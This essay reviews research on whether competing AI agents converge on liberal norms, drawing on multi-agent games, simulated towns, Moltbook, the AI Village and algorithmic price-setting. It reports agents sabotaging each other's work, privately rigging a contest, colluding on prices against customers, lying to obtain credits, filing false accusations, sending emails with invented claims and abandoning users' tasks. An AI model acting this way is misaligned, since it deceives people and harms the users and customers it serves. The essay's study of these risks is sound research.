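The argument from error correction is more persuasive, because voters don't have to know which policy is best to notice that things are going badly and remove whoever is in charge. Goldstein and Salib think this ability will be even more valuable in the far future, when nobody will know which policies work and long-lived dictators could otherwise keep bad ones in place.

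Erosion could defeat this process in two ways. First, voters may notice the problem only after they have lost the power to fix it. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* counts surviving humans as permanently disempowered only if they have lost both their influence and every realistic means of regaining it, so correction has to come before that point. Second, competition may change who the voters are. If AIs that care only about work become a majority of voters, they won't see the loss of leisure or friendship as a mistake.

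### Voters that anyone can copy

Goldstein and Salib consider how elections would have to change if AIs could vote. Raising a human voter takes years, and parents have little control over how their children vote, whereas an AI voter would be cheap to make and its maker could choose its opinions. In a country with 10,000 human voters, anyone who could afford to run 10,001 identical AI voters would win every election.

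They suggest several possible rules:

- AIs that only carry out a particular person's wishes could have no vote, since they would duplicate that person's.
- A constitution could cap the share of all votes that AIs may cast.
- The law could limit how fast AIs reproduce.
- The law could require that new AIs have randomly varied political views, or that their makers instill basic liberal values.

The last suggestion matters for the convergence claim because nobody would need to require liberal norms by law if AIs reliably developed them by dealing with one another. It puts Goldstein and Salib closer to Hanson's view of law than to Millidge's view of what competition produces.

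All these rules need an authority that can count AIs, tell one from another and inspect how their makers trained them. They also have to survive competition between countries. A country that limited AI reproduction might grow more slowly than a rival that didn't, and if the difference were one percentage point a year, it would fall far behind within a few centuries. Voters could correct their own government's mistakes, and their country could still lose to one that never held elections. Goldstein and Salib say little about this kind of competition, the kind Assadi thinks spread farming.

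### One authority or many

Fear of value erosion tends to favor central control. Under a singleton, no rival can gain by doing what the singleton forbids, so a harmful practice can't spread just because it gives an advantage. But Assadi doesn't recommend a world government, because it could become a global tyranny. He quotes the economist Bryan Caplan, who argued that a totalitarian world state could stagnate without falling behind anyone, and that its subjects would have no foreign country to compare it with. Its rulers could stay in power by following the simple rule "Avoid all change".

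Assadi suggests that a civilization run by AGIs could reset them to an earlier state whenever their goals drifted. This would undo a drift toward locust values, but it would also undo moral progress and lock in the earlier values, unless someone had worked out in advance how to tell progress from drift. Making the singleton temporary wouldn't solve the problem either, because competition would shape everything after it ended. Assadi notes that even a world government that lasted a million years would have ruled for only a tiny part of the time that life on Earth has left.

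Goldstein and Salib's argument supports a multipolar strategy, in which AI has many owners. In one of their examples, a small group with good morals seizes power and has a 20% chance of reaching a future worth 50% of the best possible one. The expected value of the seizure is 10%, assuming failure is worth nothing. A liberal society certain to reach 45% is much better. Even if the liberal society reached only 15%, the group would need more than a 30% chance of success to beat it.

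The example favors liberalism by assuming that liberal societies are certain to survive. If AI-run autocracies had a 50% chance of defeating them, and nothing of value survived the defeat, the 45% would fall to 22.5%. The group that seized power would then need a 45% chance of success instead of 90%.

Goldstein and Salib also criticize the "long reflection", a proposal that humanity spend centuries working out what is valuable before doing anything irreversible. An economy growing 3% a year becomes more than 350 times larger in 200 years. To keep the world from changing for that long, someone would have to block even ordinary growth, which would take a great deal of power.

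A more limited approach is to entrench a few rules and leave everything else open to change. An audience member at Carlsmith's talk proposed allowing every kind of value except the locusts'. Goldstein and Salib's constitutional limits on AI voters are similar. Both proposals deliberately lock in a little to protect later choices, though someone still has to enforce them. In a multipolar world, enforcement probably means treaties between the leading AI powers, and Assadi thinks such coordination may be more promising than a world government.

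How soon governments would need these treaties depends on how fast competition erodes values. If erosion takes centuries, governments can wait to see which practices do harm, and avoid entrenching rules they will regret. If digital minds can copy and modify themselves within days, much of the population could change before governments agree on what to forbid.

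## Experiments with groups of AI agents

Researchers can put a group of AI agents together for a few rounds or a few weeks and watch whether they keep agreements and punish cheating. No experiment can run long enough to show how competition might change what agents value over centuries. Most of this work uses LLM agents, which are AI agents built on large language models, often with tools and a memory.

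If the convergence claim is right, agents that start out different should end up with similar, broadly liberal rules.

### Cooperation games

*Cultural Evolution of Cooperation among LLM Agents* (Vallinder and Hughes, 2024) is the best-known early experiment, though all of its models are now obsolete. Groups of 12 agents played a donor game, and each agent started with 10 units. In each of 12 rounds, the researchers paired the agents at random, and one agent in each pair could give units to the other, which received twice the amount. No two agents met twice, so no agent could return a favor directly. But donors could see how their partner had recently treated others, so an agent with a reputation for generosity could receive more from later donors.

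After 12 rounds the richer half of the agents survived, and six new agents read the survivors' strategies before writing their own. The researchers repeated this for ten generations. Cooperation rose among agents running on Claude 3.5 Sonnet and fell among those running on GPT-4o. *In Search of Machine Normativity* (Anagnou and Salge, 2026), a review of this kind of research, reports that groups running on Gemini 1.5 Flash often collapsed. When agents could pay to punish each other, the Claude agents did so sparingly and scored somewhat higher, while the Gemini agents punished so much that they lost resources.

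In theory, all three models could have cooperated. Giving based on reputation can survive among selfish players if the chance of knowing a partner's record, multiplied by the gift's value to the recipient, exceeds what the donor gives up. Gifts doubled in value in this experiment, so donors had to know the record more than half the time, and they nearly always did. Yet only the Claude agents built up much cooperation, and runs of the same model differed.

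*Corrupted by Reasoning* (Guzman Piedrahita, Yang and colleagues, 2025) compared more models. In each of 15 rounds, seven agents received 20 tokens each and chose how many to put into a shared pot, which the researchers multiplied by 1.6 and divided equally. If all seven share one pot, an agent gets back only about 0.23 tokens for each token it puts in, so it earns most by contributing nothing while the others contribute. Agents also chose each round whether to join a group whose members could pay to reward or punish each other.

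Llama-3.3-70B contributed 18.7 tokens on average, about the same as people in the human experiment that the researchers adapted. The three other ordinary chat models contributed about 14 or 15. OpenAI's o1-mini and o1-preview, which are trained to reason at length before they answer, contributed only 5.4 and 9.2. o1-mini gave a quarter of its tokens or less in 69% of cases and o1-preview did so in 51%, while the ordinary models never gave that little.

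That seems to be evidence against the view that smarter agents will see the benefits of cooperation, but the results for a third reasoning model, o3-mini, are less clear. As the amount of reasoning increased, its average contribution rose from 9.3 to 12.6 tokens, but its earnings fell from 43.7 tokens a round to 37.0, which is less than the 40 that agents would get if nobody contributed. Agents on the highest setting had a much higher ratio of punishments to rewards. Each punishment takes one token from the punisher and three from the target, so punishment probably used up what they had gained by contributing.

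The ordinary models' cooperation also doesn't fit the theory of repeated games, which explains cooperation by the threat of punishment. GPT-4o agents joined the group that allowed punishment 98% of the time but almost never punished anyone, whereas the human players punished more often than they rewarded. These models would apparently have contributed even without the threat, probably because of how their developers trained them.

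### Shared norms or similar behavior

If every agent in a group contributes 15 tokens, the group might have a norm, the agents might be copying each other, or each might have worked out separately that 15 is a good number.

In *Behavior is Not Enough*, Muralidharan, Kwak and An (2026) tried to tell these cases apart by asking the agents. Twelve agents played a public goods game in groups of four for 20 rounds, with 10 tokens each per round. After every round, the researchers privately asked each agent what contribution was typical and what was socially acceptable. They ran every condition ten times with each of four small models.

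The agents' answers became more alike. In groups that could talk but not choose their partners, the standard deviation of answers about what was typical fell from 0.85 tokens in the first three rounds to 0.10 in the last three. For answers about what was acceptable, it fell less, from 1.01 to 0.32. The answers also predicted behavior. An agent that had given one token less than it considered acceptable tended to raise its next contribution by about 0.2 tokens, though this didn't hold for GPT-4o-mini.

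The researchers then replaced four of the twelve agents with ones that expected contributions half as large. When the group had played 20 rounds before the replacement, the difference between the newcomers and the other agents nearly vanished within five more rounds. When the group had played only 10, some of the difference remained.

This is better evidence of a shared standard than contributions alone, but the experimenters partly built that standard into the design. The instructions told agents that they could adjust to "what seems to be expected in the group" and reminded each agent of its earlier answers before its next choice. Just asking the questions raised contributions by 0.6 to 1.4 tokens, depending on the model. Also letting agents talk or choose partners had no such consistent effect.

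The results are also consistent with simple conformity. The share of discussion messages proposing something different fell from 23% in the early rounds to 5% in the late ones, while the share expressing agreement rose to 98%. Such a group would presumably pull newcomers toward a stingy standard as easily as toward a generous one.

### Payoffs that the experimenter chooses

Anagnou and Salge object to these games on a more basic level because the experimenter supplies both the world and the goal. Vallinder and Hughes told their agents to end up with as many units as possible. Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues didn't state a goal, but they told their agents that they were in a public goods game and explained the payoffs, and a language model's training data probably includes a lot about such games. Anagnou and Salge conclude that the results follow largely from the payoffs, as older mathematical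 models would predict. In real use, a company might tell its purchasing agent to get a good deal, but nobody would score the agent on the deal or on how pleasant it was to the supplier's agent.

I think this is right about what the games leave out, but it overstates how much the payoffs explain. In the donor game, cooperation rose with one model and fell with another even though the payoffs were the same, so differences between the models must also have affected the results.

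Anagnou and Salge would count a pattern of behavior as a norm only if it passes three tests:

1. Behavior becomes more uniform across the group.
2. The pattern disappears when members can no longer reward or punish each other, or at least it once depended on their doing so.
3. When researchers run the group again under similar conditions, it can settle on a different pattern, as some countries drive on the left and others on the right.

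One experiment that passes is a naming game played by groups of 24 agents. Two agents at a time each picked one of ten names, gaining 100 points if they matched and losing 50 if they didn't. Each group settled on a single name, but the name differed between runs. A follow-up using pairs of words found that above a certain group size, every group that reached agreement chose the same word, because small preferences in the model grew stronger as agents influenced each other. This threshold ranged from two agents to about ten thousand, depending on the model and the words.

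Under the third test, Anagnou and Salge wouldn't call property and contract norms if every AI society arrived at them regardless of its history. They would class that outcome with the race among high-speed trading firms, where the structure of the market pushes every firm toward the same maximum speed. The convergence claim requires that kind of inevitability, whether or not the result is called a norm. If AI societies can settle on many different rules, liberal rules are only one possible outcome.

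Some evidence supports the second picture. Anagnou and Salge cite a well-known result that punishment can keep almost any custom in place, whether or not it benefits the group. In an experiment they describe, researchers prompted agents to be very bold and vengeful. In two of ten runs, nearly all the agents cheated, and agents punished those who had punished the cheats, apparently for disturbing the peace.

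Scarcity can also change how agents behave. In another simulation, agents had no score to maximize and were told only that they would die if they ran out of energy. When energy became extremely scarce, the strongest models attacked other agents, at rates reaching over 80%.

### False accusations

When selfish agents tell each other who has cheated, they have a reason to lie. *Norm Enforcement for AI Agents* (Ye and Steinhardt, 2026) studies what happens when some of them lie.

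The researchers built three simulated settings: agents marketing products on social media, chatbots competing for users, and fishing businesses sharing a lake. They adapted the rules for each setting from real policies, such as Meta's advertising standards. Agents could report one another for breaking the rules, and at first any report removed the accused agent for the rest of the 15 rounds.

Half the agents in each simulation were bad. The researchers made some of them by training a model on bad advice and insecure computer code, which had nothing to do with marketing or fishing. Earlier research showed that this kind of training can make a model misbehave well beyond the subjects it was trained on. Other bad agents had instructions to win at all costs, in some cases with a hint or an order to abuse the reports.

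The agents trained on bad data broke the rules more often, as expected. They also filed false reports against competitors, although nobody had trained or told them to. In the marketing and chatbot settings, honest agents disappeared almost as fast as dishonest ones.

In the fishing setting, the same badly trained agents mostly told the truth. An agent that overfishes harms everyone who uses the lake, so even a selfish agent gains by reporting the real culprit. In the marketing setting, an agent gains by getting rid of any competitor. This difference supports Barnett's view that unaligned agents will uphold a rule when it serves them, but it also shows that this condition can be narrow. Agents told to win at all costs filed many false reports even in the fishing setting.

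Ye and Steinhardt then tried several ways to make reporting harder to abuse. Having a small AI model check each report helped, but a liar whose report failed could try again next round without penalty. Removing any agent that filed a false report worked very well against agents told to abuse the system. But it did worse than removing agents at random against the badly trained chatbots, partly because honest agents also make mistakes.

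The most reliable method gave each agent a reputation for accurate reporting. An agent with *v* valid and *f* false reports has a reputation of:

(2 + v) / (3 + v + f)

Everyone starts at 2/3, which is just enough for one report to trigger a check. An agent with a lower reputation needs others to report the same target. Under this formula a liar can keep its reputation at 2/3 by filing two valid reports for each false one. To stop that, Ye and Steinhardt made each false report count more than the last, replacing *f* with:

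k × (1 + 2 + ... + f)

When k is 3, one false report lowers a new agent's reputation to 1/3, and the agent needs six valid reports to recover. A second false report lowers it to 1/6, and the agent then needs 18 valid reports to recover. This version came first or second in 11 of the 12 tested combinations of setting and bad agent.

So rules can survive among agents that include many bad ones, if someone designs the enforcement carefully. But Ye and Steinhardt wrote the rules, ran the checks and removed the offenders themselves, so this doesn't show that agents would arrive at good enforcement on their own. They also point out that a smarter agent might attack the model that does the checking, which their agents didn't try.

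### Five simulated towns

The company Emergence AI gave its agents much more freedom. *Emergence World* (Akkil, Kokku and colleagues, 2026) set up five simulated towns with ten agents each and ran them for 15 days. The towns had more than 40 places, including a library, a police station and a town hall. Agents had more than 120 tools for talking, writing, trading, punching each other and setting fire to buildings. They had to keep up their energy and died if it ran out.

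Four towns each ran on a single model, and the fifth mixed all four. The characters, rules and starting resources were the same everywhere.

| Town | Alive after 15 days | Crime | Votes in favor of proposals | Articles added to the constitution | Confirmed deceptions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 10 | None | 98% | 32 | 18 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 10 | Extreme | Between 55% and 85% | 12 | 5 |
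| Mixed | 3 | Medium | Around 55% | 15 | 12 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 0 | Extreme | High, on few proposals | 0 | 4 |
| GPT-5-mini | 0 | Low | No votes | 0 | 0 |

The Claude town looks the most like a liberal society, and nobody in it committed a crime. But its agents didn't invent their institutions. Akkil and colleagues gave every town a constitution that banned theft, violence, arson, deception and hoarding, and repeated the bans in the agents' instructions and tool descriptions. They also supplied the voting system, which required 70% approval to pass a proposal. The Claude agents kept rules they were given and added to them, which is less than the convergence claim predicts.

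The agents also voted almost uniformly, with 98% of their 332 votes on 58 proposals in favor. Akkil and colleagues treat anything above 85% as rubber-stamping, though they see the number of votes as some evidence that the agents were really taking part.

The Claude agents were also not especially honest, although the crime figures don't show this. In the most common deception, an agent told others that it had no credits left and would shut down unless they sent it some, when the town's records showed that it still had credits. The researchers confirmed 18 such cases in the Claude town, more than in any other town. They excluded 11 other deceptions there that agents had announced as experiments.

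The other towns had the same constitution. All the Grok agents died within four days. The Gemini agents all survived, and their votes were split enough to suggest real debate, but crime rose steadily throughout the 15 days. The GPT-5-mini agents committed few crimes, cast no votes and died out.

These results are hard to reconcile with a strong version of the convergence claim, because the towns met several of Millidge's conditions. The agents began with equal resources, remembered how others had treated them, could talk and trade, and could vote to punish or remove a member. Yet the towns diverged within the first week and didn't converge later. Agents also seldom completed the deals they proposed. The Grok agents made about 25 offers to buy votes, but the researchers could confirm only two such trades across all five towns, and in one of them the recipient publicly returned the money.

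In the mixed town, some models behaved differently than they had among copies of themselves. Grok agents broke the rules in 0.4% of their actions, down from 4.6% in the Grok town. The rate for Gemini agents fell from 5.3% to 4.2%, and two of them committed 91% of the town's crimes. Claude agents, which had committed no crimes among themselves, committed three in 8,168 actions. Akkil and colleagues conclude that how well an agent behaves depends partly on the agents around it.

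The change in Claude is too small to mean much. Grok's is large, but it may partly reflect which characters the Grok agents played. In later experiments with a Grok model, one character, Anchor, committed most of the crimes, and in the mixed town Anchor ran on Gemini. That probably isn't the whole explanation, because another character, Kade, also broke the rules in 3.6% of actions in the Grok town.

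Akkil and colleagues ran each town several times and report the same broad outcome each time, but their figures come from one representative run per town. They also chose fairly cheap models, although each company had stronger ones. The table is therefore neither a ranking of companies nor a forecast of what the best models would do.

### Enforcing the town's rules

Agents in the original towns could report a crime at the police station, but nothing happened when they did. In *Guardrails Between Agents*, Hyland-Wood, Robinson and Ewin (2026) tested whether enforcement would help. Emergence AI hadn't released its software, so they built their own smaller version of the town, with 39 tools. They ran it 79 times, for two or three simulated days each, with ten agents per run. All the agents used a Grok model, because the original Grok town had done badly.

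In 18 runs, the software blocked every attempted crime, 341 in total, so no crimes occurred. Some agents still died because they ran out of energy.

Punishing crime afterward worked much less well. When agents could report crimes only at the police station, each of the two sets of runs with enforcement had about 260 crimes, compared with 191 in the runs without it. Few victims walked to the station. When agents could report from anywhere, they reported about a third of crimes. In the runs that relied on ordinary witnesses for proof, 42% of reports led to a conviction and there were 154 crimes, compared with 92% and 118 crimes in the runs that used a signed record of every action.

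Anchor committed 86% of those crimes and received 54 of the 57 punishments. A punished agent typically committed another crime within an hour of simulated time. Criminals also targeted the agents who had reported them.

Hyland-Wood and colleagues take this as a sign that punishment may not deter LLM agents as it deters people. Another possible reason is that the expected penalty was smaller than the gain. By their own rough figures, a typical crime earned the criminal 80 points of influence, and a conviction took away 210. With a third of crimes reported, the expected penalty was about 69 points even if every report led to a conviction. Agents would have had to report more than 38% of crimes for the expected penalty to exceed the gain.

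Incentives can't fully explain the crimes either. When the researchers made influence worthless, crime fell in three of six comparisons and rose in the other three. Anchor's character description included an instruction to "manufacture productive conflict", and Anchor seems to have followed it whatever the incentives. Among the other nine characters, crimes fell from 28 with witnesses to 11 with the signed record. But the agents with the signed record were also told that a reported crime was always proven, so either the proof itself or being told about it could have caused the drop.

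The last set of runs is more directly relevant to who should be in control. The researchers divided the agents among three organizations and let one organization run the town's software. When that organization was honest, there were no crimes. When they programmed it to cheat, it let its own agents commit 71 crimes, upheld none of the 42 complaints against them, and convicted innocent agents on all 55 of its false reports. When every organization checked every action for itself, the same tricks failed.

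The researchers acknowledge that those results follow from how they programmed the cheating. They did not program how the agents responded to it. The agents filed more complaints on the second day than on the first, although none had succeeded, and no agent proposed removing a member of the cheating organization. Millidge expects weaker parties to band together against a stronger one that abuses its power, but these agents did not try to do so within the two days, although they had the votes to try.

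Hyland-Wood and colleagues designed the record-keeping system they tested, so they have an interest in its success. They announced their predictions in advance and published every run, including those where the predictions failed. A single troublemaker running on one company's model dominated the results, which is a larger limitation than the conflict of interest.

Designed institutions also did better in other experiments they cite. In a comparison called CoopEval, contracts and mediators sustained far more cooperation than repeated dealing or reputation. In a simulated market of 18 agents, a mediator that guaranteed both sides of every trade worked better than punishments or a court. These results fit Salib and Goldstein's case for giving AIs legal contracts better than they fit Millidge's expectation that agents would develop the rules through competition.

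### Truces, cartels and conformity

The strongest laboratory evidence for the convergence claim comes from an experiment in Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026). Three copies of a model each had to rewrite the same program in a different programming language, and at first none of them knew about the others. With every model that Anthropic tested, the agents soon decided that someone was obstructing them on purpose. They disabled each other's accounts and wrote disguised programs to shut down each other's work.

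How the fights ended depended on the model. Anthropic ran 120 of them for each. With Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6, most ended by force or didn't end at all. With Mythos 5, a newer and much stronger model, 98% ended in a truce. The agents often apologized, removed their hostile programs and asked for a human to step in. In several runs they held a contest to see which version ran fastest, and the losers gave way. (The agent using the language Rust had privately looked for a fair-sounding test that Rust would win.)

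Nobody gave these agents a constitution, and their goals conflicted, so this experiment is closer to what Millidge describes than the simulated towns are. But all three agents were copies of one model from Anthropic, which tries to train its models to behave well. The experiment can't show whether Mythos 5 makes peace because it is more capable or because Anthropic trained it differently. Anthropic doubts that coordination follows from intelligence, and notes that its strongest models often locked the other agents out before agreeing to a truce.

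Peace among the agents also had a downside for some of their users, because the agents that lost the contest abandoned the job those users had given them. That may have been sensible, but it shows that agents can be fair to each other in ways that disadvantage the people they work for.

Anthropic's pricing experiment shows the same pattern more starkly. Between three and eight agents sold goods that cost each of them the same amount, and each was instructed to maximize its own profit. They agreed on minimum prices by the third round when they had a private channel, and even without any way to talk, they matched each other's prices to the penny by watching the public listings. The sellers cooperated well, but at what would have been their customers' expense. Evidence like this supports premise 1 (that AIs adopt cooperative norms with one another) but counts against premise 3 (that they apply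 those norms to humans).

A study that Anagnou and Salge describe is also discouraging for premise 3. Researchers asked language models to choose between descriptions of the same kind of product, research paper or film. The models, which weren't told who had written each description, favored those written by language models more often than human judges did. Preferring AI-written text is very different from denying someone legal rights, but AIs that chose suppliers or employees this way would disadvantage people who did their own writing.

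So far, different models have not converged. Changing the model changed the outcome of the donor game, the public goods game, the simulated towns and the fights over the program. The mixed town is weak evidence that models can influence each other, but its agents ended up far from agreement.

Copies of one model act alike, mainly because they start alike. When Anthropic asked 30 agents to build a game together, 18 of them chose the same name for their part of the project. In a repeated prisoner's dilemma where agents could talk, they all picked the same strategy and cheated at the same moment. This uniformity can produce a peaceful town or a sudden collapse, depending on what the model does.

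Agents also defer to each other too easily. In one study that Anagnou and Salge cite, models heard their peers argue for one side of a question with no right answer. Five of the six models were more likely to agree with their peers if the vote was public, if it would affect a performance review, or if they would have to keep working with those peers. Anthropic tested groups of four in which each agent had a fact that the others lacked, and the group needed all the facts to choose correctly. A single agent with all the facts was almost always right. Groups running on most models were right only 17% to 36% of the time, because agents did not share their facts or dropped them once the others seemed to agree. Groups running on Mythos 5 were right about 85% of the time.

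Conformity can look like a liberal norm from the outside because both keep the peace, but conformity does so by getting rid of disagreement rather than protecting people who disagree. In the Claude town, 98% of votes were in favor, so there was very little disagreement to tolerate, and the town's calm is little evidence of tolerance. The mixed town had plenty of disagreement, and it lost seven of its ten agents.

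## AI agents dealing with one another in real use

In an experiment, researchers choose the payoffs, the characters and when it ends. AI agents now also interact outside experiments, where they have different owners and sometimes handle real money.

### Complaints without consequences on Moltbook

Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, opened in January 2026. Agents post, comment, vote and form communities, as people do on the forum site Reddit, and humans may only watch. Most of the agents run on OpenClaw, free software that keeps an agent working on its owner's computer.

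In *MoltNet*, Feng, Huang and colleagues (2026) looked for norms in the 189 communities with at least 100 posts. They grouped each community's posts by similar content, then had a language model read the ten most typical posts in each group and judge whether they followed a clear convention. In 130 communities (69%), at least one group did.

That is weak evidence of norms, because agents can share a format without anyone expecting or enforcing it. Some of the conventions were also spam. A token-trading scheme called mbc-20 produced 57% of all posts, and its nearly identical messages could count as a convention.

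Feng and colleagues found 886 posts by agents discussing the spam scheme in communities unrelated to cryptocurrency. Of these, 305 were complaints, including some from communities that the spam had never reached.

But the agents did little besides complain. *Form Without Function* (Zerhoudi, Ghosh Dastidar and colleagues, 2026) looked for penalties across 6.7 million comments and found that only 1,084 had received a downvote. It found no evidence that agents enforced norms. The study that counted objections covers much the same weeks, but penalties matter more for the convergence claim, because objections alone don't make cheating unprofitable.

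Agents on Moltbook also rarely dealt with each other more than once. Only 3.3% of interactions were mutual, compared with 22% to 60% on human platforms, and 91% of agents that wrote posts never returned to their own threads. The theory of repeated games explains little about agents that meet only once.

An earlier study, *OpenClaw Agents on Moltbook* (Manik and Wang, 2026), had more hopeful results. It found that posts containing instructions drew more warnings than other posts. But it identified instructions by words such as "use" and "should", which also appear in harmless posts, and it had no data on whether any agent followed the instructions or heeded the warnings.

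Moltbook resembles human forums statistically. De Marzo, Marin and Garcia (2026), in *Collective Behavior of AI Agents*, found that activity is very unequal and that attention to posts fades over time, as it does among people. Such patterns can arise among users who share no rules.

### How much humans steered

Moltbook claimed to have 1.5 million agents, but its unsecured database showed that about 17,000 people operated them (Li, 2026, *The Moltbook Illusion*). The same security hole let humans post as any agent.

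Li tried to identify the autonomous agents by their timing. An agent working alone runs on a schedule, whereas a person may prompt one at any hour. For each of 9,838 agents, Li divided the standard deviation of the gaps between posts by the average gap. The ratio was below 0.5 for 15.3% of agents, which suggested they were autonomous. It was above 1 for another 54.8%, which suggested human influence, and the rest were unclear.

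This test probably misses many autonomous agents. Suppose an agent visits exactly every four hours but posts on only one visit in five, at random. Its ratio would be √(1 − 0.2), or about 0.89, so Li would class it as unclear. To count as autonomous, it would have to post on more than three-quarters of its visits. Partway through Li's two weeks of data, Moltbook also told agents to check in every half hour instead of every few hours, which could make even a punctual agent look erratic.

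Li's evidence of mass manipulation doesn't depend on the ratio. Four accounts wrote 32% of all comments, often within a second of each other, until the platform intervened and their share fell to 0.5%. Li also traced six viral stories, including a crustacean-themed religion and manifestos against humanity, and found that none clearly began with an autonomous agent, though that finding relies partly on the timing test.

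Even an agent that keeps its own schedule follows files that its owner wrote. *When Agents Talk* (2026) reports that these files set an agent's beliefs, personality and posting rules. In interviews for *Looking for Something Weird to Happen* (2026), users said they chose the material and the general direction but left individual posts to the agent. One user's agent described a similar division, saying that its strategy was fixed but the execution was its own.

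Moltbook itself also steered agents, through a checklist that they downloaded every half hour. Zerhoudi and colleagues used archived copies to see what happened when the instructions changed. When Moltbook limited what new agents could do on their first day, their average number of actions fell from 33 to 4. Agents mostly ignored general advice to upvote good posts, and after upvoting became an explicit step, the share of comments with an upvote rose only from 4.4% to 4.8%. Zerhoudi and colleagues conclude that agents follow the checklist step by step, but their evidence is stronger for limits than for social behavior.

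Lee, Bu and colleagues (2026), in *Toward a Science of AI Agent Societies*, argue that no real society of AI agents exists yet. They say such a society would need autonomy, shared rules, members with their own objectives, and a large population that interacts over time. They say Moltbook has the population but find only limited evidence of autonomy or individual objectives.

Agents on Moltbook may also have had little reason to cooperate. *The Crowd in the Machine* (2026) suggests that agents coordinate when they share a task that matters, and most agents on Moltbook shared no such task.

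### Cooperation and friction in the AI Village

The AI Village gives agents such tasks. AI Digest, a research group, runs it in public with models from developers including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and DeepSeek. Each agent has its own computer and internet access, and the agents share a group chat. The project began in April 2025 with four agents and had 27 by August 2026.

Agents in AI Village often help each other. According to *AI Village Reacts to HuggingFace Incident*, agents from every developer helped their rivals in 2025, even when they were supposed to be competing to sell the most merchandise. In 2026 they sometimes agreed to collaborate and sometimes chose to compete, and the project's staff don't know why. The help in 2025 looks more like a trained habit than trade, since the agents needed nothing in return. They also lost little by helping, because nobody rewards or selects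 them for winning.

Agents also deceive each other. The staff have caught DeepSeek-V3.2 doing so most often. Claude Sonnet 4.6 refused to go along when DeepSeek tried to impose a made-up performance measure on Gemini 2.5 Pro, which had been struggling. Agents sometimes correct others that are looking for ways to game a score, but they also accept many instructions from each other for no clear reason.

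This trust can waste a lot of time. Tekofsky's *What did we learn from the AI Village in 2025?* describes how OpenAI's o3 hallucinated a list of 93 contacts for an event. Every other agent came to treat the list as real, and the group spent more than eight hours on it.

The agents also punished the innocent. In one exercise, they built a video game together while secret saboteurs tried to slip in references to eggs, and the group could vote to exclude a suspect for the day. Tekofsky reports in *Can Agents Fool Each Other?* that DeepSeek-V3.2 decided the spacing in GPT-5's code spelled out "EGG", and the others voted unanimously to exclude GPT-5, which had never been a saboteur. They also excluded an agent called Claude Code after a technical fault. According to Kozobarich in *What To Expect When You're Expecting (A World of Multi-Agent Systems)*, the agents let their vote stand after staff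 explained the fault, and one later recorded that Claude Code had lied about it. The agents could vote and punish, but they lacked the reliable standard of evidence and working appeal that liberal norms require to protect individuals from a mistaken majority.

Some of the worst behavior affected outsiders. While trying to reduce global poverty, the agents built a website that checks whether people qualify for benefits and offered it to charities. Heifer International politely declined. The agents treated this as evidence of interest, and eventually told others that Heifer was using the tool to check more than 100 million people. During this project and a later one, Claude agents tried to send about 300 emails, most of which contained invented claims, though only dozens reached anyone.

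It isn't clear that the agents meant to lie, though a charity that relied on the emails would have been misled either way. Tekofsky's team reviewed 109,000 summaries of the agents' reasoning and found only 64 cases in which an agent said it intended to make something up and then did. The low count is only partly reassuring, because agents also made self-serving false claims without expressing any such intention.

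The agents still depended heavily on people. They raised about $2,000 for charity in 2025, when humans could join the chat. In 2026, more capable agents in a chat closed to humans raised only $510. Tekofsky's *More capable AI, less money raised* attributes the drop mainly to less interest from human viewers, who had been the main donors.

The Village has only one copy of each model, and each copy has its own accumulated memories, so another copy might behave differently. Tekofsky therefore calls the events "existence proofs", which show what agents can do but not how often they would do it.

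Larger groups with a serious task can also lose good norms quickly. Import AI (2026), a newsletter, describes a Google DeepMind paper in which 100 agents worked on mathematics problems. Some learned to cheat, and cheating suddenly spread through the group. Others tried to stop the cheating but lacked the tools.

### What drivers paid at German petrol stations

The best measurements of software dealing with software come from programs that set petrol prices automatically, an older and simpler technology than AI agents. These programs became widely available in Germany in 2017. *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition* (Assad, Clark and colleagues, 2024) examines what happened to stations' margins, the difference between what they charge for fuel and what it costs them.

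No public record showed which stations had bought the software, so the researchers inferred it from prices. They looked for sudden, lasting changes in how a station set its prices, such as more frequent adjustments. Most of these changes came around the time the software spread.

Simply comparing stations with and without the software could mislead, because a station might adopt it in response to changes in its local market. The researchers therefore used adoption decisions by each brand's headquarters to predict which stations would adopt. A headquarters decides for many stations at once, so its choice is less likely to reflect conditions in any one station's market.

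In an early version of the study, Assad and colleagues found that adopting the software raised margins by 9%, but only at stations with local competitors. If the software had only been better at predicting demand, stations without competitors should have gained too. In markets with two stations, average margins didn't change when one adopted the software, but rose by 28% when both did. At that rate, a margin of 10 cents a liter would rise to 12.8 cents, and drivers would pay the extra 2.8 cents.

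A likely explanation is that the programs made price cuts unprofitable. A station normally cuts its price to win customers from its rival. If the rival's software detects and matches the cut within minutes, the station wins few customers and earns less from each. This is a repeated prisoner's dilemma in which each station "cooperates" by keeping its price high, and a price cut is quickly detected and certain to be punished. The study doesn't show that anyone designed the software to do this or that the stations made an agreement.

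The stations' restraint toward each other left drivers worse off, even though the drivers had money that the stations wanted. Cooperation among agents therefore need not benefit outsiders, even those with something to offer. This extends the concern beyond humans who are too weak to trade, who are an obvious worry in game theory.

The stations also kept to the liberal norms, in that they stole nothing, broke no contracts and forced nobody to buy. The study is therefore consistent with premise 3 (that AIs would leave humans safe and in possession of what they own), but it shows that humans could keep their property and still steadily lose money to agents that get along with each other. Competition law may not help much, because it generally requires proof of an agreement, as *Who Leads and Who Collects* (2026) explains.

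### Language models that set prices

Earlier experiments found that simple learning programs could arrive at high prices by trial and error. *Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents* (2026) notes that this is harder in practice, because such programs often need long training and competitors may be able to exploit them. LLM agents don't need that training. In experiments by Fish and colleagues, they reached prices above the competitive level without being told to collude, as did Anthropic's sellers.

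Variety among sellers may protect customers. In *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* (2026), pairs of similar LLM agents colluded readily. When the researchers paired an LLM agent with a program that learned by trial and error, the LLM agent tried to signal cooperation through its prices, but the other program couldn't interpret the signals. The LLM agent then cut its prices defensively, and the two never settled into stable collusion.

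This is an argument for a multipolar strategy, but it reverses the usual reasoning. Supporters of the convergence claim want many different agents because they expect them to cooperate, whereas here the differences between the agents helped customers by preventing cooperation. Having more sellers should help for the same reason, since both theory and experiments with people suggest that collusion gets harder as the number of firms grows.

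The experiment mixed two very different kinds of software, though. Rival companies' language models are much more alike, so they might interpret each other's signals well enough to collude.

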